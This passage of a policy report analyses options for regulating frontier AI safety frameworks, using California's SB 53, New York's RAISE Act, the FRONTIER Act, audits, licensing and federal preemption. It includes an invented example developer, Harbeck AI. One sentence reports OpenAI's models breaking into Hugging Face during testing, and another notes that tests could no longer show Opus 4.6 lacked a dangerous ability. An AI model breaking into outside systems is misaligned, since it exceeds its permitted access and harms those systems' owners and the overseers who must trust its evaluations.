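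California built its case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, so another company's lawyers might conclude that it should disclose less. SB 53 limits this risk by requiring companies to publish some information, but that requirement isn't certain to last. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is challenging a different California law, on disclosing training data, on free speech grounds. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that some legal experts fear a broad appeal ruling could undo other transparency laws too. Deception law would survive such a ruling, but it would cover only what companies chose to publish.

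### Working tool or enforceable promise

Stelling and colleagues describe two jobs a framework can do. It can help a company's own staff learn how to manage new risks, in which case vague or changeable wording is not a serious flaw. It can also let regulators, customers and the public hold the company to what it wrote. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks suit the first job better, but they don't say which job frameworks should do.

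There is a serious case for treating a framework as a working tool. Tests go out of date, and a firm promise can pressure staff to find that a model is below the threshold, as Karnofsky believed Anthropic's promise to pause did. If every sentence in a framework can end up in court, lawyers will weaken most of them with words like "may".

On the other hand, companies publish these documents and cite them to win the trust of governments and customers. Under SB 53, the state can already hold a large developer to its framework, whatever its authors intended. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also shows that a flexible rule does little to constrain a company that can decide what the rule means on the day it releases a model.

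How far to excuse a noncommittal "may" should probably depend on the part of the framework. Companies control who approves a release, who audits the records, and what they publish and when. None of that depends on unsolved science, so there is little excuse for a "may" in those passages. The same goes for much of the security around model weights. A company that adopted the best existing provisions would score 74% on SaferAI's scale for that security and 40% for safeguards against misuse, probably because security teams can borrow established methods.

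There is a stronger case for treating thresholds as working tools, since nobody yet knows how to set them well. But a company can still firmly promise to follow a procedure, such as publishing how it interprets a trigger before testing a model that might meet it. If OpenAI had done so, the Midas Project could have disputed the interpretation before anyone knew which one would favour the company.

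## Deciding what the law should require

OpenAI had no legal duty to publish its reading of the cyber rule before it tested GPT-5.3-Codex. A legislature could create such a duty, and some lawmakers want much stronger measures, up to requiring companies to get permission before releasing a model.

Two mistakes by Harbeck AI, the invented developer, show how the options differ. Harbeck sets its biology threshold at a tenfold improvement in people's scores. No model could reach it, because people without the model already get 20% of the steps right and ten times that is 200%. Three weeks after release, an engineer replaces the tested filter with a cheaper one.

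| What the law requires | The impossible threshold | The swapped filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (frameworks stay voluntary) | Harbeck need not tell anyone | Harbeck need not tell anyone |
| Publication of the framework | Outsiders can see it and object | Probably stays hidden |
| Compliance with the published text | Lawful | Unlawful, if someone finds out |
| A yearly outside audit of compliance | Lawful | The auditor has a fair chance of finding it |
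| Minimum standards set by government | Unlawful, if a standard covers it | Unlawful, but hard to find without an audit |
| Permission before release | The regulator can refuse | Happens after the regulator has said yes |

Even the strongest legal requirement doesn't replace the weaker ones. A regulator that approved Harbeck's model in March wouldn't know which filter was running in April unless someone kept checking.

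### Leaving frameworks voluntary

The White House prefers this option. When six companies signed its accord in September, President Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing", as Basu reported. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argues against licensing and for voluntary testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that evaluates AI models. CAISI has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to CSIS.

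The companies agreed to these arrangements without a statute, and they can change them as quickly as the technology changes. They also have less reason to use cautious legal wording in their frameworks when nobody can sue over them.

The system fails when one company declines to take part or drops out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the accord but argued that a single company breaking its commitments is enough to endanger the public (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). But Karpf doesn't want the industry to police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow.

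### Requiring companies to publish and comply

Publishing a safety framework takes little extra work for a company that already has one, and it gives lawmakers evidence. *Trust but Verify* defends SB 53 as a critical first step but argues that it should not be the last. It recommends that California get better information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

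The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in 2025 that SB 53 would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. It said the law lacked a way to verify compliance, standards for what companies promise, a way to keep the rules current, and emergency powers. A company could lawfully publish a framework that amounted to "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". If the company later discovered a catastrophic risk in a model already in use, SB 53 wouldn't require it to reduce that risk.

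ARI also predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That prediction has held up fairly well, since a watchdog group rather than a state inspector raised the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. ARI preferred New York's RAISE Act because the legislature's version required reasonable safeguards and banned releases that posed unreasonable risks, but the law Governor Hochul signed left out that ban.

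A duty to comply also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic already writes one framework for the law and another for its own policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that companies could treat compulsory risk reports the same way, and can't see how to specify a report that would be hard to game. Amodei's proposal partly addresses this by calling for independent auditors to check risk assessments, and for the assessments to cover training and internal use as well as release.

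### Requiring outside audits

Illinois has adopted an audit requirement, and a pending Michigan bill would do the same. An auditor could discover Harbeck's swapped filter without waiting for a whistleblower. But audits require fees and staff time and carry some risk of leaks, and few people are qualified to do them.

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would use two kinds of audit, depending on a developer's size. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new frontier model. A "large" developer would also need a third-party auditor to certify that it follows its own framework. A "very large" one would need a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether its safety practices are adequate.

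This is a good division because it saves the scarcest expertise for the companies that could do the most damage. But reviewing adequacy requires a definition of adequate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the tech trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a Washington panel on 1 December that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure. It also reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, said lawmakers there were working out how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

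Amodei would add evaluators who work inside the companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let such evaluators in, but according to thezvi, neither gives them quite the access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property.

### Setting minimum standards

Minimum standards would limit a company's freedom to decide what it promises. In its blueprint for a federal law, ARI (2026) proposes that government officials test models and inspect safety practices from the outset, to confirm that each company follows its framework and that the framework is good enough. Under the blueprint, the government would also set binding standards on a fixed cycle, fine companies that fall short, and issue emergency orders that a court could promptly review. Private verifiers could help later, but the government would accredit them and assign them to companies, so Harbeck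 could not pick a lenient one.

Under this option, Harbeck's threshold would be illegal even though the company had published it and followed it fully. Officials would have to pick good standards and keep them current, which is difficult. A score on the Cybench hacking test, written into law in early 2025, would have been out of date within about a year. ARI recognises this and wants an agency to be able to update the rules, since amending a federal statute can take years.

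A legislature could also regulate the form of a threshold and leave the figure to the company, so officials wouldn't need to know the right number. It could require every large developer to state its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, show how each threshold keeps risk within that tolerance, and, before testing, publish its interpretation of any ambiguous trigger. Under this rule, Harbeck would have had to show its working, and somebody would have noticed the 200%. A company could still choose a tolerance that is far too high, so the rule would probably work best alongside an adequacy review for the largest developers.

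### Requiring permission before release

Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for compulsory vetting and suggests that either CAISI or licensed private verifiers could decide whether a model is safe to release. Of the options here, only this one lets an official stop a dangerous model before the public gets it, which matters most for irreversible harms.

Amodei's proposal is closer to a veto than a licence. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. He also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build the next one.

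That wait would usually leave Anthropic's researchers working about one model behind if it applied to each new top model, since the company released them in February, April, June and September 2026. According to InfoCom, Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait by itself, much shorter than the one Amodei wants for everybody. The gap fits his argument that a company will slow down further when its rivals have to do the same.

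OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and want laboratories to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. They published this proposal on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

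A rule that applied only at release would miss some of the most worrying events so far, such as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them. It is therefore important that Amodei's plan also covers training and internal use. But a regulator would also face the problem Anthropic had with Opus 4.6, which did so well on most of the tests for a dangerous ability that they could no longer show it lacked that ability. Officials would then be guessing too, and they might feel pressure to approve a model worth billions.

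In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) considers rules on how people use AI broadly feasible, but he thinks traditional regulation is much weaker when applied to building more capable systems at the global frontier. An American permit wouldn't bind a laboratory in China. To address this, Amodei proposes blocking chip and equipment sales to China and cutting off remote access to data centres, so that American companies can be careful without falling behind.

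### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began with a discussion draft in June that would have preempted state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that its sponsors want it to focus on the largest developers and most advanced models.

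The bill covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas make up most of what the three state laws cover.

On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would change the clause to preserve state laws more protective than the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revised bill would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. According to a Politico report summarised in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

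Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will have enough votes to pass a bill in the House, but not the 60 needed to end a filibuster in the Senate, and they will be far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House could respond coolly. At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, expected a comprehensive law within a year.

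### One national rule or several

No federal statute overrides the state frontier laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created the task force to sue states and made those with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the agency has no such power (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

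The courts haven't settled the question, but the administration has had some success without them. Colorado replaced its act with a milder one in May, before any judge had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, the White House called Fiefia's frontier bill "unfixable", and it died in the state senate after a House committee had passed it unanimously. The bill used California's computing and revenue thresholds and its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, but added a child protection plan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). So the White House was objecting to more than differences between states' thresholds.

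Schruers argues that companies need one consistent standard because states may define AI products differently, and that these differences hurt small firms most. His association's economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on the economist's assumption that AI adoption would speed up as a result. The estimate covers every kind of state AI law, and states passed 131 of them in 2025 alone.

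The three states' laws on frontier frameworks differ little and cover the same ten subjects. Harbeck faced seven reporting deadlines in about two weeks after thieves stole its model weights, but four came from the EU and would remain under a national law. The case for a single national rule would be much stronger if two states imposed duties that no single document could satisfy, such as one requiring a company to publish details that the other required it to keep secret.

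Fiefia would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and let the federal government handle catastrophic risks. But he objects to freezing state law, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". In June he and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze. Amodei wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling". ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would let federal law override state law only if the federal framework met minimum conditions, and only for the specific functions Congress had taken over.

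A federal floor can also lead to disputes. Suppose the federal law required a review of a framework's adequacy every two years, while Illinois required a yearly audit of compliance. Each would be stricter in one respect, and a court would have to decide whether the Illinois audit was "more protective". Congress could avoid much of this litigation by listing the state duties that survive.

### Whether companies know more than regulators could

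*Trust but Verify* relies on the companies' expertise, and they do know more about their own models than outsiders do. But METR, an outside organisation that isn't large, was able to find flaws in Anthropic's staff survey because Anthropic gave it non-public information. A law could give a regulator the same access.

Some decisions in a framework don't need much knowledge of AI. The public should decide how many deaths a company may risk, and the company's engineers have no special authority on that question.

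The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI should provide better evidence. If they find little in a year that the staff had missed, that would favour leaving methods to the companies. If they regularly find things the staff had missed, that would favour giving officials more power, provided the government could recruit people able to do the same. Recruiting them may be hard because so few people outside the companies do this work.

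### Whether company-written rules get weaker

As Zhu's count showed, the texts have become looser in important places, although companies have also added new promises. The texts don't always show what a company will do, since Anthropic was stricter with Mythos Preview than its policy required.

CSIS found that legislation has moved towards what the industry already does. This matters because a law that only makes companies follow their own safety frameworks lets them lower the legal standard by editing those frameworks, without a vote by a legislature.

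New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" takes effect on 1 January 2027. Researchers could use Zhu's method to compare the frameworks companies write for the law before and after that date. If the thresholds become more definite, that would suggest that publication and a duty to comply are enough to stop the weakening. If the documents become vaguer, lawmakers should move on to minimum standards.

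### Regulatory capture and small developers

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is meant to control. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, adding that they don't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026), by White House economists, makes the same argument in general terms, describing complex rules as a moat around established firms. The studies it cites are about regulation in general, so they show that the danger is real but not that Amodei's plan would cause it.

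Sacks is right that fixed costs take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A $2 million audit would cost Harbeck 0.1% of its $2 billion revenue, Marlow Labs 1% of its $200 million, and a start-up earning $5 million 40%. But the Illinois audit applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act applies only to those that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Neither would apply to a firm that adapts a small model for an insurance office.

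His objection could become stronger with time. Mondaq reports projections that more than 200 models will have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2030, so a threshold that covers a few very large companies today may soon cover much smaller firms. A revenue threshold is the obvious way to protect those firms, and lawmakers could also raise the computing threshold. Either change would leave more models outside the law, and VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

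Thresholds also tempt companies to stay just below them. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* compares computing thresholds with the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. A developer might similarly count its training runs in ways that keep it below the threshold.

Amodei's requests make regulatory capture a less convincing explanation for his proposal. A company trying to use the law against competitors would normally want Congress to override state laws and shield it from lawsuits. Amodei opposes any broad override and says that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from liability. But a compulsory wait for everyone could help keep the leading company in front, and Anthropic currently leads and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

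The rules' effect on competition will be easier to measure than anyone's motives. From January, large frontier developers active in New York must file a disclosure statement, which should give officials a yearly count of these companies. If computing gets cheaper but the count does not rise, and several companies report training runs or revenues just under the thresholds, Sacks will have good evidence that the rules are keeping competitors out.
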